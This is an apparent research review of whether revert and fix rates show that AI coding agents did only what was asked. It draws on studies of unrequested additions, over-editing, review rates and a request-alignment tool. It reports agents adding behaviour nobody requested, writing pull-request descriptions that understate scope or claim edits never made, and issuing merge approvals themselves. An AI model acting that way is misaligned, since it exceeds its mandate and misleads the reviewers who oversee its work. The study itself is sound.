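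- Correctly flagged: 0.90 × 50 = 45
- Wrongly flagged: 0.10 × 950 = 95
- Estimated share: (45 + 95) ÷ 1,000 = 14%

The labeller classifies 90% of all reverts correctly, but two thirds of the reverts it flags are flagged wrongly, and the estimated share is nearly three times the true share. Kappa, at only 0.43, reflects these errors better than the 90% accuracy does.

The same errors make differences between groups look smaller. If the true share for people's changes were 2%, the labeller would report 11.6%. Agents' changes would then appear to have this problem 1.2 times as often as people's, when they actually have it 2.5 times as often.

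Researchers can correct the estimate if they know the error rates. In this example, subtracting the 10% false-positive rate from 14% and dividing by 0.80 (the 90% detection rate minus the 10% false-positive rate) gives the true 5%. But using an estimated false-positive rate of 12% would give 2.6%, and using 8% would give 7.3%. Measuring a rare cause therefore requires a large hand-labelled sample, including many reverts that the labeller did not flag.

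Rahman and colleagues made a similar correction for defect fixes. Under the majority vote, the corrected shares were 24.0% for the human-supervised agents' code, 24.4% for Devin's and 23.6% for people's, with margins of error of about three to five percentage points. An error of five points matters little for a category that makes up a quarter of the commits, but the true share of a category measured at 5% could be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

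### A labelling procedure

Researchers could avoid many of these errors with the following procedure:

1. Confirm that the later commit undid or repaired the agent's change, and check whether the team relanded any of it.
2. Divide the affected code into separate edits, such as the JSON option and the date format, and label each one. A revert can then have several causes.
3. For each edit, record the symptom, the faulty content and the reason separately, along with the evidence for each. Changed plans, faults in other components and precautionary reverts need their own labels.
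4. Look for the original request, later instructions and any standing rules that applied at the time. Use "unrequested addition" only if these records are complete enough to show that nobody asked for the edit and the task didn't need it.
5. If the evidence is missing, choose "cannot be determined" for that level only. Researchers without the request for number 412 could still record that the date format broke the report.
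6. Have two people label the same cases independently, preferably without knowing whether an agent or a person wrote the code. Report their agreement on each level before they settle their differences.
7. Report the undetermined cases as part of the total.

Herzig and colleagues instead kept a report's original category when the report was unclear. This avoided adding new errors but kept any old ones, and it hid how often there was too little evidence to choose a category.

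The last step can change a result considerably. Suppose researchers can determine the reason for 47% of reverts, the share that Shimagaki and colleagues classified, and a tenth of those involve unrequested additions. Between 4.7% and 57.7% of all reverts could then involve such additions. The low figure assumes that none of the undetermined cases do, and the high figure assumes that they all do.

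## How often was the cause something extra that nobody asked for?

Nobody seems to have published how often unrequested additions caused reverts of merged agent changes. The nearest figure is 22%, but it covers a category that combines overengineering with unintended side effects, and most of the reverts it is based on probably happened before a merge. Agents and people both write code that their tasks don't need, but on one large benchmark most AI models left less of it than the human developers had.

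### A lead of one commit

The 22% comes from *When AI Code Doesn't Stick*, in which Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026) studied 33,580 agent pull requests containing 86,315 commits. They entered the paper in a research challenge that used AIDev as its dataset, so the pull requests almost certainly date from December 24, 2024 to July 30, 2025. They found at least one reverting commit in 2.66% of the pull requests, then read 500 reverting commits and sorted the reasons into eight categories and 25 narrower themes.

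The counts below are worked out from the published percentages, which all fit a total of 497 commits.

| Reason for the revert | Share | Commits |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended side effects and overengineering | 22.33% | 111 |
| Functional incorrectness | 22.13% | 110 |
| Code quality | 17.71% | 88 |
| Dependency management | 12.47% | 62 |
| The other four categories together | 25.35% | 126 |

The top category leads by one commit. With a sample of this size, its true share could plausibly be from 19% to 26%, and the range for functional errors is almost the same. Disagreement between labellers adds to the uncertainty.

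A bigger problem is that the top category combines unintended side effects with overengineering. The study's abstract gives no separate figures for the two, so its 22% is not a count of unrequested additions. Suppose the agent had to split the export function in two to write JSON, and the split broke the existing spreadsheet export. That is an unintended side effect, but the request needed the edit and the agent got it wrong, so it counts as a missing or broken part. If the agent instead built a plug-in system for dozens of future file formats, that would be overengineering, with or without side effects.

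The share could also exceed 22%, because a revert filed under dependency management might remove a library that nobody wanted, and one filed under code quality might remove a redundant helper function. If a third of the top category involved unrequested additions and no other category did, the share would be 7%. If all of the top category did, along with half of the code quality and dependency problems, the share would be 37%.

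Oukay and colleagues conclude that agents struggle mainly with managing scope and understanding context, rather than with purely functional defects, but this depends on how the categories are grouped. Fewer than a quarter of the reverts were classified as functional errors. If most of the side effects were bugs, functional problems could make up as much as 44% of the reverts, or 57% if dependency problems are counted too. "Understanding context" is also broad enough to cover nearly any mistake in an unfamiliar project.

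The abstract doesn't compare agents with people, so we can't tell from it whether agents go beyond what was asked more often than people do. The 2016 study by Shimagaki and colleagues doesn't provide a human figure for comparison, because none of its 13 reasons for human reverts matches an unrequested addition.

### A strict and a broad definition

Two studies could examine the same reverts and report very different shares, depending on what they count as "extra". It helps to calculate the share in two ways, both as a percentage of all reverts of merged agent changes:

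- **Strict:** the team reverted the change because of behaviour that nobody had requested and the task didn't need.
- **Broad:** the strict cases, plus reverts prompted by needless code that added no behaviour of its own, plus reverts that removed something unrequested although another fault had prompted them.

The table applies both definitions to different versions of pull request 412.

| What happened | Strict | Broad |
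|---|---|---|
| The new date format broke the nightly report | Yes | Yes |
| An unrequested XML option worked, but nobody wanted to maintain it | Yes | Yes |
| The JSON option worked, but a needless plug-in system made the code hard to follow | No | Yes |
| The team reverted because of the quotation marks, and the date change went too | No | Yes |
| Splitting the export function, which JSON required, broke the spreadsheet export | No | No |

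The strict share is better evidence of whether agents exceed their instructions and whether doing so causes trouble. The broad share measures how often a failed change contains code nobody asked for, even if that code did no harm. Calculating either share requires access to the original request. The same definitions work for follow-up fixes, with "repaired" in place of "reverted".

### Most of these reverts probably came before a merge

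Oukay and colleagues describe reverted changes as ones that people judged unsuitable "after integration", but their main figure counts pull requests that contain a reverting commit. AIDev lists each pull request's commits and, as Kraishan notes, has no history from after the merge. A commit that reverts a merged pull request normally appears in a different pull request or directly on the main branch.

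So a reverting commit inside an agent's pull request usually undoes earlier work in that pull request. If a reviewer had noticed the date change in pull request 412 before the merge and asked the agent to remove it, the agent could have made such a commit. Some reverting commits may undo merged work, for example when a developer asked an agent to reverse an older change, but the abstract doesn't give a number.

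The large differences between agents fit this explanation. Only 0.7% of Codex's pull requests contained a reverting commit, compared with 7.6% of Copilot's. Kraishan found review records for just 5.4% of Codex's pull requests and 51.2% of Copilot's, which drew an average of 3.6 human reviews. A pull request that goes through several rounds of review has more chances to gain a reverting commit. Copilot's higher rate may therefore reflect how people work with it more than how reliable its code is. The studies of reverts after a merge found no clear difference between Copilot and people.

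Copilot opened about 15% of the pull requests in the curated subset, but by these rates it accounts for roughly 380 of the 890 with a reverting commit, or 42%. If the 500 commits were a random sample, a large share of the reasons for reverts come from reviews of Copilot's pull requests.

Many of these pull requests never merged. In Kraishan's data, 83% of Codex's pull requests merged but only 43% of Copilot's. If the pull requests with a reverting commit merged at each agent's usual rate, about 55% of them merged.

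### Testing whether code was needed

A common way to measure surplus code without waiting for a revert is to compare the size of an agent's patch (its set of edits) with that of the original developer's patch for the same task. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, point out that agents' patches are consistently longer and warn that they can be bloated and hard to check. But the extra length may come from additional tests.

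Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, tested need directly. They work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and they ran 18 AI models in GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent that developers use from a terminal. They analysed 7,660 successful runs. Of these, 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real Python tasks, and 932 were on DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five languages. For each run, they:

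1. divided the final patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines;
2. removed one block and left the rest of the patch in place;
3. ran the task's tests again, and called the block needed if a test now failed and unneeded if they all still passed;
4. put the block back and repeated the test with the next one.

They applied the same procedure to the developers' own patches. On SWE-bench Verified, on average, 11.3% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 13.6% in a developer's. Eleven of the 18 models left clearly less unneeded code than developers, four showed no clear difference, and three versions of Gemini Flash left more. On DeepSWE, the averages were 20.3% for agents and 21.5% for developers.

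These averages give every patch equal weight, including the many small ones. A patch with one block of code always scores perfectly, because removing the block removes the solution. If every block counts equally instead, about 26% of the agents' blocks and 33% of the developers' blocks on SWE-bench Verified were unneeded.

The procedure can mistake necessary code for surplus. Suppose number 412 had handled quotation marks correctly in a separate block, but no test exported a note with a quotation in it. The tests would pass without that block, so the procedure would classify it as unneeded. The procedure can also miss surplus code that shares a block with essential code.

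### Unneeded code that changes behaviour

To find needed blocks of code that the tests had overlooked, Goel and colleagues had an AI model write small scripts that called the changed code. They ran each script on the agent's full patch, on the patch without the block, and on the developer's solution. The table shows the results for 3,559 blocks that the tests had marked as unneeded.

| Result | Blocks |
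|---|---|
| The developer's solution behaved like the full patch, so the block was probably needed | 1,263 (35.5%) |
| The developer's solution behaved like the patch without the block | 1,586 (44.6%) |
| Mixed results, or the developer's solution matched neither version | 302 (8.5%) |
| The block made no difference to behaviour | 408 (11.5%) |

Goel and colleagues call the 1,586 blocks unrequested changes in behaviour. Their count is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring additions like the new date format, but it is approximate because they compared the agent's work with one developer's solution, not with the request. An agent that handled a case the developer had forgotten would also be counted as making an unrequested change.

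With these extra checks, the unneeded share fell to 7.5% for agents and 3.0% for developers, which reverses the earlier result. But the comparison favours developers because it uses their solution as the standard, so any change in behaviour that a developer made counts as needed, even if nobody asked for it. When the researchers counted every change in behaviour as needed for both groups, agents did slightly better again, with 2.2% unneeded. None of these tests shows whether agents add unrequested behaviour more often than people do.

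Agents added 83% of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks in the study while writing the solution itself. Only 154 blocks came from steps where the agent was exploring or reproducing the problem, so cleaning up temporary code left over from debugging would remove little of the surplus.

More capable models don't necessarily write less unneeded code. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded blocks per task and Flash left 1.23. On DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. This supports treating unneeded code and broken code as separate problems.

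The agents were also poor at finding their own unneeded code. When Goel and colleagues asked the models to justify every block of code and remove any they couldn't justify, the models found only 35.5% of the unneeded code, and about a third of what they removed was needed.

Extra tests and documentation complicate the broad definition. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but only 1.09 times as many outside test files. Of the extra edits on SWE-bench Verified, 61% were tests, 13% were documentation and 21% were code. Many teams expect tests with every change, so counting them as unrequested would greatly inflate the surplus. The added tests were also useful, catching 68% of the small bugs that the researchers planted in a subset of the patches.

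### When surplus code breaks something

Goel and colleagues studied only patches that passed the tests, so they left out surplus code that made a patch fail, which is the kind most likely to cause a revert. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a case from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The task was to add an option for extra header rows when writing tables in one text format. An agent working alone solved it in 24 lines.

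The researchers then had other AI agents criticise the main agent's plan. One of their questions was what would happen if a user called the read function separately. In response, the main agent added a read method and removed an existing variable, and the resulting 32-line patch failed the hidden tests.

*Adversarial Review* treats both edits as outside the task. That is debatable for the read method, since people who write a table with extra header rows may well want to read it back. If a team had merged and then reverted this patch, labellers could reasonably have disagreed about whether the cause was an unrequested addition or a faulty attempt to complete the feature.

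### What reviewers remove or refuse

Reviewers catch some surplus code before it merges. *What to Cut?* (Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,664 merged agent pull requests from 197 Python projects in AIDev. The pull requests added 12,343 methods (named blocks of code) when they opened, and 323 of those (2.6%) were gone by the time they merged. The researchers used a tool to avoid counting renamed or moved methods as deletions.

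The figure is low partly because about three quarters of the pull requests merged without revisions. In the 397 that had revisions, 9.9% of the methods disappeared. Those pull requests may have needed more work to begin with, so closer review of the others wouldn't necessarily have removed as much.

A deleted method may have been requested. Watanabe and colleagues note that developers sometimes delete methods because requirements or designs change, or because the project already has code that does the same job. An unrequested method can also survive because nobody checked whether it was needed. The study doesn't compare agents with human developers.

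The study does show that unnecessary code is hard to recognise by reading it. GPT-4o, an older AI model, found only 2.6% of the methods that developers later deleted. In one case, it predicted that developers would keep a method because the code was clear and followed good practice. A model trained on features such as a method's length and the number of words in its name found 82.5% of the deleted methods, but developers deleted only about one in 20 of the methods it flagged.

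Projects sometimes reject a whole pull request because it adds something they didn't want. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorted 600 rejected agent pull requests by hand and attributed 24 of the rejections (4%) to unwanted features, compared with 19 to incorrect implementations and 15 to incomplete ones. However, the developer may have asked the agent to build the unwanted feature, in which case the agent followed its instructions and the disagreement was between the developer and the project's maintainer.

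In the sample studied in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), reviewers rejected 1.5% of the agent pull requests for being too large, but none of the human ones. Size is a weak sign of unrequested work, though, because a large change may contain only what the developer asked for.

### What is known about reverts after a merge

The studies that count reverts after a merge, such as those by Kraishan and by Khosravani and Mockus, don't record whether anyone asked for the code. The labels that Takerngsaksiri et al. and Rahman et al. gave to later fixes and edits don't record this either.

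Two results may be signs of extra code, but neither shows whether anyone had asked for it. In Khemissi and colleagues' data, follow-ups by agents retired earlier agent code more often than follow-ups by people did, but in only about ten cases. In Pham and Ghaleb's data, functions added by agents disappeared sooner than those added by people.

The 22% from Oukay and colleagues may not hold for merged changes. Reviewers read the code, so they can object to a needless option even if it works. After the merge, people mostly react to symptoms, so a harmless addition may stay for years, which would lower the share of reverts caused by surplus code. But tests and reviewers look mainly for problems with the requested feature, so the bugs that remain after the merge could more often be in something nobody thought to check, like the date format in number 412.

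Most studies found between 1 and 14 reverts per 1,000 merged agent changes, so even if every revert had removed an unrequested addition, no more than about 14 changes per 1,000 would have been reverted for that reason. If 22% of the reverts had removed one, the figure would be between 0.2 and 3 per 1,000. These figures leave out additions that developers repaired, removed without a recognisable revert, or never noticed.

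A better estimate wouldn't need a very large sample. Greptile's customers reverted roughly 450 of the agent changes they merged in one month of 2026. If labellers could classify all of them reliably and found that 10% met the strict definition, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. Obtaining the developers' original requests would be harder than finding enough reverts.

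## Does a low revert or fix rate show that agents did what was asked?

A low revert rate is good evidence that merged changes rarely cause enough trouble for a team to remove them. It is much weaker evidence that agents followed their instructions, because people revert only what they notice and object to.

### Why a low rate counts for something

Reverting a change is deliberate and takes a fair amount of work. Someone has to trace a problem to that change, decide that the project is better off without it, resolve conflicts with later edits, and explain the decision to whoever wanted the feature. The people who revert code depend on it, so their decisions are stronger evidence than a test score or a stranger's opinion of its style.

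In most of the large comparisons, teams reverted agents' changes no more often than people's, although Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a higher rate of follow-up fixes for agents. Teams would probably revert more of the agents' changes if agents often added behaviour that broke things people use every day.

The argument works best for departures from the request that are visible and harmful, like the date format in pull request 412, which broke a report within days. It works less well for omissions. If the pull request had left archived customers out of the JSON export, a developer would probably have added them in a new pull request instead of reverting an option that worked for all other customers. The argument hardly works at all for an unrequested addition that causes no obvious trouble.

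### How an unrequested addition survives

Often nobody notices the addition. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied fixes meant to make programs faster, which should normally leave the programs' behaviour unchanged. They identified 1,262 such fixes by agents in a newer version of AIDev and re-ran 30 that had merged and had changed a test. Of these 30 merged fixes, 14 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be from 28% to 66%, and some of the new behaviour may be harmless. The study also didn't compare agents' fixes with humans' fixes.

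A reviewer who relies on the agent's description may miss additions it leaves out. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found descriptions that understated the scope of a change or claimed edits the agent had never made. But only 1.7% of pull requests had descriptions that were highly inconsistent with the code, so misleading descriptions probably explain only a small part of what reviewers miss.

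Sometimes nobody runs the new code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a change by Devin to Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages. Devin added a call that used an undefined variable, "cache", so the function would crash whenever it reached that line. The maintainer removed the faulty code 42 days later. An extra option that works could last much longer, because it wouldn't cause a crash.

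Other code can also come to depend on the addition. Suppose the accounting team builds a spreadsheet around number 412's new date format. Restoring the old format would break the spreadsheet, so the easiest choice is to keep the new format and document it, and a year later it looks like a requirement.

Finally, an addition can disappear without a revert. If a developer rewrites the export command and leaves out the date format, the commit history shows only a routine rewrite.

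### Flaws that stay in the code

Liu and colleagues measured how long a different kind of flaw lasts. They collected about 302,600 commits with explicit signs of AI authorship from 6,299 GitHub repositories, covering Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin. They used static analysis, which scans code for known bad patterns without running it, on each changed file before and after the commit. They counted a new warning only if it was on a line the commit had changed, then looked for the same warning in the latest version of the repository.

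Of the 464,900 warnings they tracked, 22.7% were still there.

| Time since the commit | Warnings tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

If developers removed these flaws at a steady pace, far fewer of the oldest ones would remain. The flat pattern suggests that most removals happen early and the remaining flaws tend to stay. However, the age groups come from different commits and may not be comparable.

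The other 77.3% may include flaws that nobody fixed on purpose, because Liu and colleagues also counted a flaw as resolved if someone had deleted or rewritten the file. They collected commits from every branch but checked only the latest version of the repository, so some of the missing flaws may have been in code that never merged. Judging by the published error rates, 48 of the 99 flaws in the sample they checked by hand had survived, about twice the overall share of 22.7%. That sample may come from only a few commits, but the difference is a reason not to treat 22.7% as precise.

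These warnings are only an indirect measure of unrequested behaviour. Of the warnings, 89.3% were code smells, which are patterns that make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it, such as unused variables. The scanners apply general rules without access to the request, so they would probably not flag the new date format, which is good code, but would flag a careless error handler inside the JSON option that the developer had asked for.

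Unrequested behaviour may well survive more often than these flaws do, because scanners can't identify what nobody asked for. Many projects automatically run scanners similar to those in the study, which gives developers a list of flaws to fix. In Stirling-PDF, for example, a maintainer removed an unused variable one day after Claude added it, in a commit titled "Fix TypeScript linting error". Liu and colleagues couldn't reliably identify code written without AI, so they didn't include a human baseline, and their results don't show whether agents' flaws last longer than people's.

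### Reverts depend on who is looking

A low revert rate can result from careful review before the merge, which removes faults that would have caused trouble later. It can also result from almost nobody checking the code after the merge, since closer checking would find more faults and raise the rate.

Duma and colleagues found no record of a human taking part in the review of 84% of agent pull requests in AIDev's curated subset. This high share mostly reflects which projects use agents. In repositories that also appear in the human sample, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agent pull requests and 30.8% of human ones.

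In those reviews, however, about a quarter of people's comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with less than 2% on human pull requests. Excluding instructions to AI tools and commands to other automated tools, people wrote about 43 comments per 100 agent pull requests and 74 per 100 human ones. These counts include brief remarks such as "LGTM" ("looks good to me") and omit people who read the code without commenting.

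A recorded approval doesn't prove that a person looked at the change. At the financial technology startup studied in *Who Approved This?* (2026), agents issued some of the commands that approved and merged pull requests. The session transcripts show that an agent issued a command, but not who decided that it should.

In at least one field, reviewers also write fewer comments per line of code than they used to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studied 2,135 public AI repositories, comparing the first quarter of 2024, when no AI-written pull requests could be detected, with October 2025 to June 2026. Among merged changes without a trace of AI, the share with a human review stayed near 80%. But reviewers wrote about four comments per 1,000 lines in early 2024, and by June 2026 the rate had fallen to 46% of that level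 for these changes and 36% for changes with a trace of AI.

This decline is partly because the median regular contributor submitted nearly three times as many lines as in 2024. Reviewers may be reading as much as before but spreading their comments over more code. Each line still gets less discussion, so a small unrequested edit is probably more likely to pass without comment.

Bodkin and colleagues found a lower review rate for AI-written changes than for others, typically by about 8 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when they weighted repositories by their number of contributors. The difference was much larger for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. The share of these accounts' changes with a human review fell from about half in early 2024 to below 30% in 2026. The researchers selected these accounts by volume and didn't check how many used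 AI.

For each of 177 projects, Xia and Miller estimated a hazard ratio for how much sooner agents' lines changed after the merge than people's did. They then tested whether six characteristics of the project could predict that ratio. The ratio was about 6% higher where the share of pull requests merged without review was 10 percentage points higher.

This evidence is modest because the confidence interval only just excludes no effect, the six characteristics together explained 6% of the variation between projects, and teams that skip review may also give agents different work. The ratio also counts every kind of edit, including harmless ones. Still, the direction of the effect is consistent with reviewers catching faults that would otherwise need later changes. If they do, the same agent would look better in a project with careful reviewers.

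### Equal additions, three times the reverts

A calculation shows how much reviewers' attention after the merge can matter. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes from each of two agents, and 6% of each agent's changes contain an unrequested addition. Agent A works on the online shop, where reviewers look back over many merged changes and notice 30% of the additions. Agent B works on internal tools, where reviewers notice 10%. Each team reverts half of the additions it notices and keeps or repairs the rest.

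Reverts = merged changes × share with an addition × share noticed × share of those reverted

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with an unrequested addition | 60 | 60 |
| Noticed after the merge | 18 | 6 |
| Reverted | 9 | 3 |
| Never noticed | 42 | 54 |

Agent A has three times as many reverts as Agent B, although both went beyond their instructions equally often. Agent B's changes also leave more unnoticed additions in the company's software. Even if Agent B made 100 additions instead of 60, it would have only 5 reverts and still look better than Agent A.

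The company could estimate the true rates by comparing a random sample of merged changes with the original requests. In 200 changes from each agent, it would expect to find about 12 additions, whether or not anyone had noticed them.

### Why agent and human rates are hard to compare

People choose which tasks to give to agents. In Microsoft's dotnet/runtime repository, Copilot could open a pull request only when a maintainer asked for one. On one day in October 2025, a developer assigned it more than 20 issues, choosing ones that seemed clear and manageable. Microsoft warns that people tend to keep complex work that needs judgement for themselves, so agent and human pull requests are "fundamentally different populations".

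Task selection alone could produce differences as large as those in the revert studies. Suppose teams revert 0.3% of routine changes and 1.5% of difficult ones, whoever writes them. If 90% of an agent's tasks are routine but only half of people's are, the agent's revert rate will be 0.42% and the human rate 0.9%. Comparing changes within one repository doesn't solve this, because teams can still give agents and people different tasks within that repository.

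An agent can also follow a request and still produce a change that nobody should keep. One of the birthday-party issues was a proposal that .NET reject certain text-search patterns it currently accepted. Copilot made the change but had to alter existing tests to do so. The developer realised from those tests that the old behaviour was deliberate and closed the pull request. If the change had been merged and later reverted, the revert would have counted against an agent that had followed the request.

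The human baseline may also include agents' work. A Microsoft developer reports, from conversations with colleagues, that most of the team's pull requests now involve significant use of AI. *Who Approved This?* labels pull requests without an agent's marker "unmarked, not human-written", because the engineers also used agents. If agents wrote half of the changes in a human baseline, a study would find only half of the true difference between agents and humans.

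Quick repairs can also lower the revert rate. A team may revert a change if finding the bug would take a person all afternoon, but merge a fix instead if an agent can propose one in minutes. The revert rate would then fall even if the original changes were no better. Counting reverts and fixes together would help, although it would still miss faults that nobody has noticed, and He and colleagues' placebo test showed how easily ordinary work can look like extra bug fixing.

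### The same task on agents' code and people's code

An experiment can avoid the problem of task selection. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested whether an agent finds it harder to build on code by an agent than on code by a person. They started with 1,377 tasks from four collections of real programming problems and did the following for each:

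1. They removed the contents of the functions involved, leaving only their names and inputs.
2. They asked an agent to write the missing code, and kept the result only if it passed the tests for the existing behaviour without already solving the next task.
3. They gave the same agent the original task twice, once on top of the agent's code and once on top of the human developers' code.
4. They ran the same tests on both results.

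The table shows the difference in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points. A negative number means the agent did worse on agent-written code.

| Task collection | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

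Agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Some of the gaps amount to very few tasks, because the FeatBench comparison has only 16 tasks and each SWE-bench Multilingual gap appears to come from a single task. The overall pattern is clearer. In the 454 cases where an agent succeeded on only one version, it was the human version 64.3% of the time. *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, an abstract from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, appears to describe the same experiment. It mentions only drops, of 1.0 to 13.0 points, but the full results are more mixed.

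Standard measures of the complexity and length of the first agent's code didn't explain the gap. Changes to how the code checked its inputs or handled errors, such as rejecting a value that the human version accepted, were a better predictor. When the first agent had made such a change, the odds that only the human version would lead to success were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92).

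These altered checks are close to the kind of addition that a revert rate misses. The agent's code had passed every test of the existing behaviour, so a team could easily have merged it. When Patel and colleagues examined failures on agent-written code, an AI judge found that the second task had left the altered behaviour as it was in 85.9% of cases. The judge linked that behaviour directly to the failed test in 20.6%. In a real project, the team would probably blame the second change, and the first would not be counted as reverted or fixed.

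The experiment may favour the human code, because developers wrote the tests for the later task with that code in mind. Each agent tried each task only once, and all four models are now old. The experiment also didn't include people working on agents' code. Borg (2025) describes a preregistered experiment in which some participants extended a Java web application and others then developed it further. It found no consistent signs that using AI assistants had made the code harder to maintain, but assistants that help a person write code may have different effects from agents that work alone.

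### Comparing a change with its request

Meta has built a tool that checks whether an agent did what was asked more directly than a revert or fix rate does. In *From Code Review to Code Critique*, Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026) distinguish failures to follow instructions from "unrequested changes". They consider some unrequested changes useful, such as adding a missing safety check.

The tool infers what the developer wanted from the conversation with the agent, the change's description and any linked documents. A separate step uses only the code to list what the agent did. An AI model then compares the two and gives the change a score from 0 (fully aligned) to 100. On 118 changes that people had also scored, the model's scores agreed closely with theirs (a weighted kappa of 0.907).

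Meta's trial also suggests that defects and departures from the request can be separate problems. Developers had traced no defects to the changes that their authors reviewed with the tool, yet showing the scores reduced misalignment by an additional 5.76 points (p = 0.026). The researchers chose the 118 test changes to cover every level of misalignment evenly, so that sample can't show how common unrequested changes are. The score penalises additions only if they are risky or clearly out of scope, so an agent could add something that seems useful but that nobody requested and still receive a perfect score.
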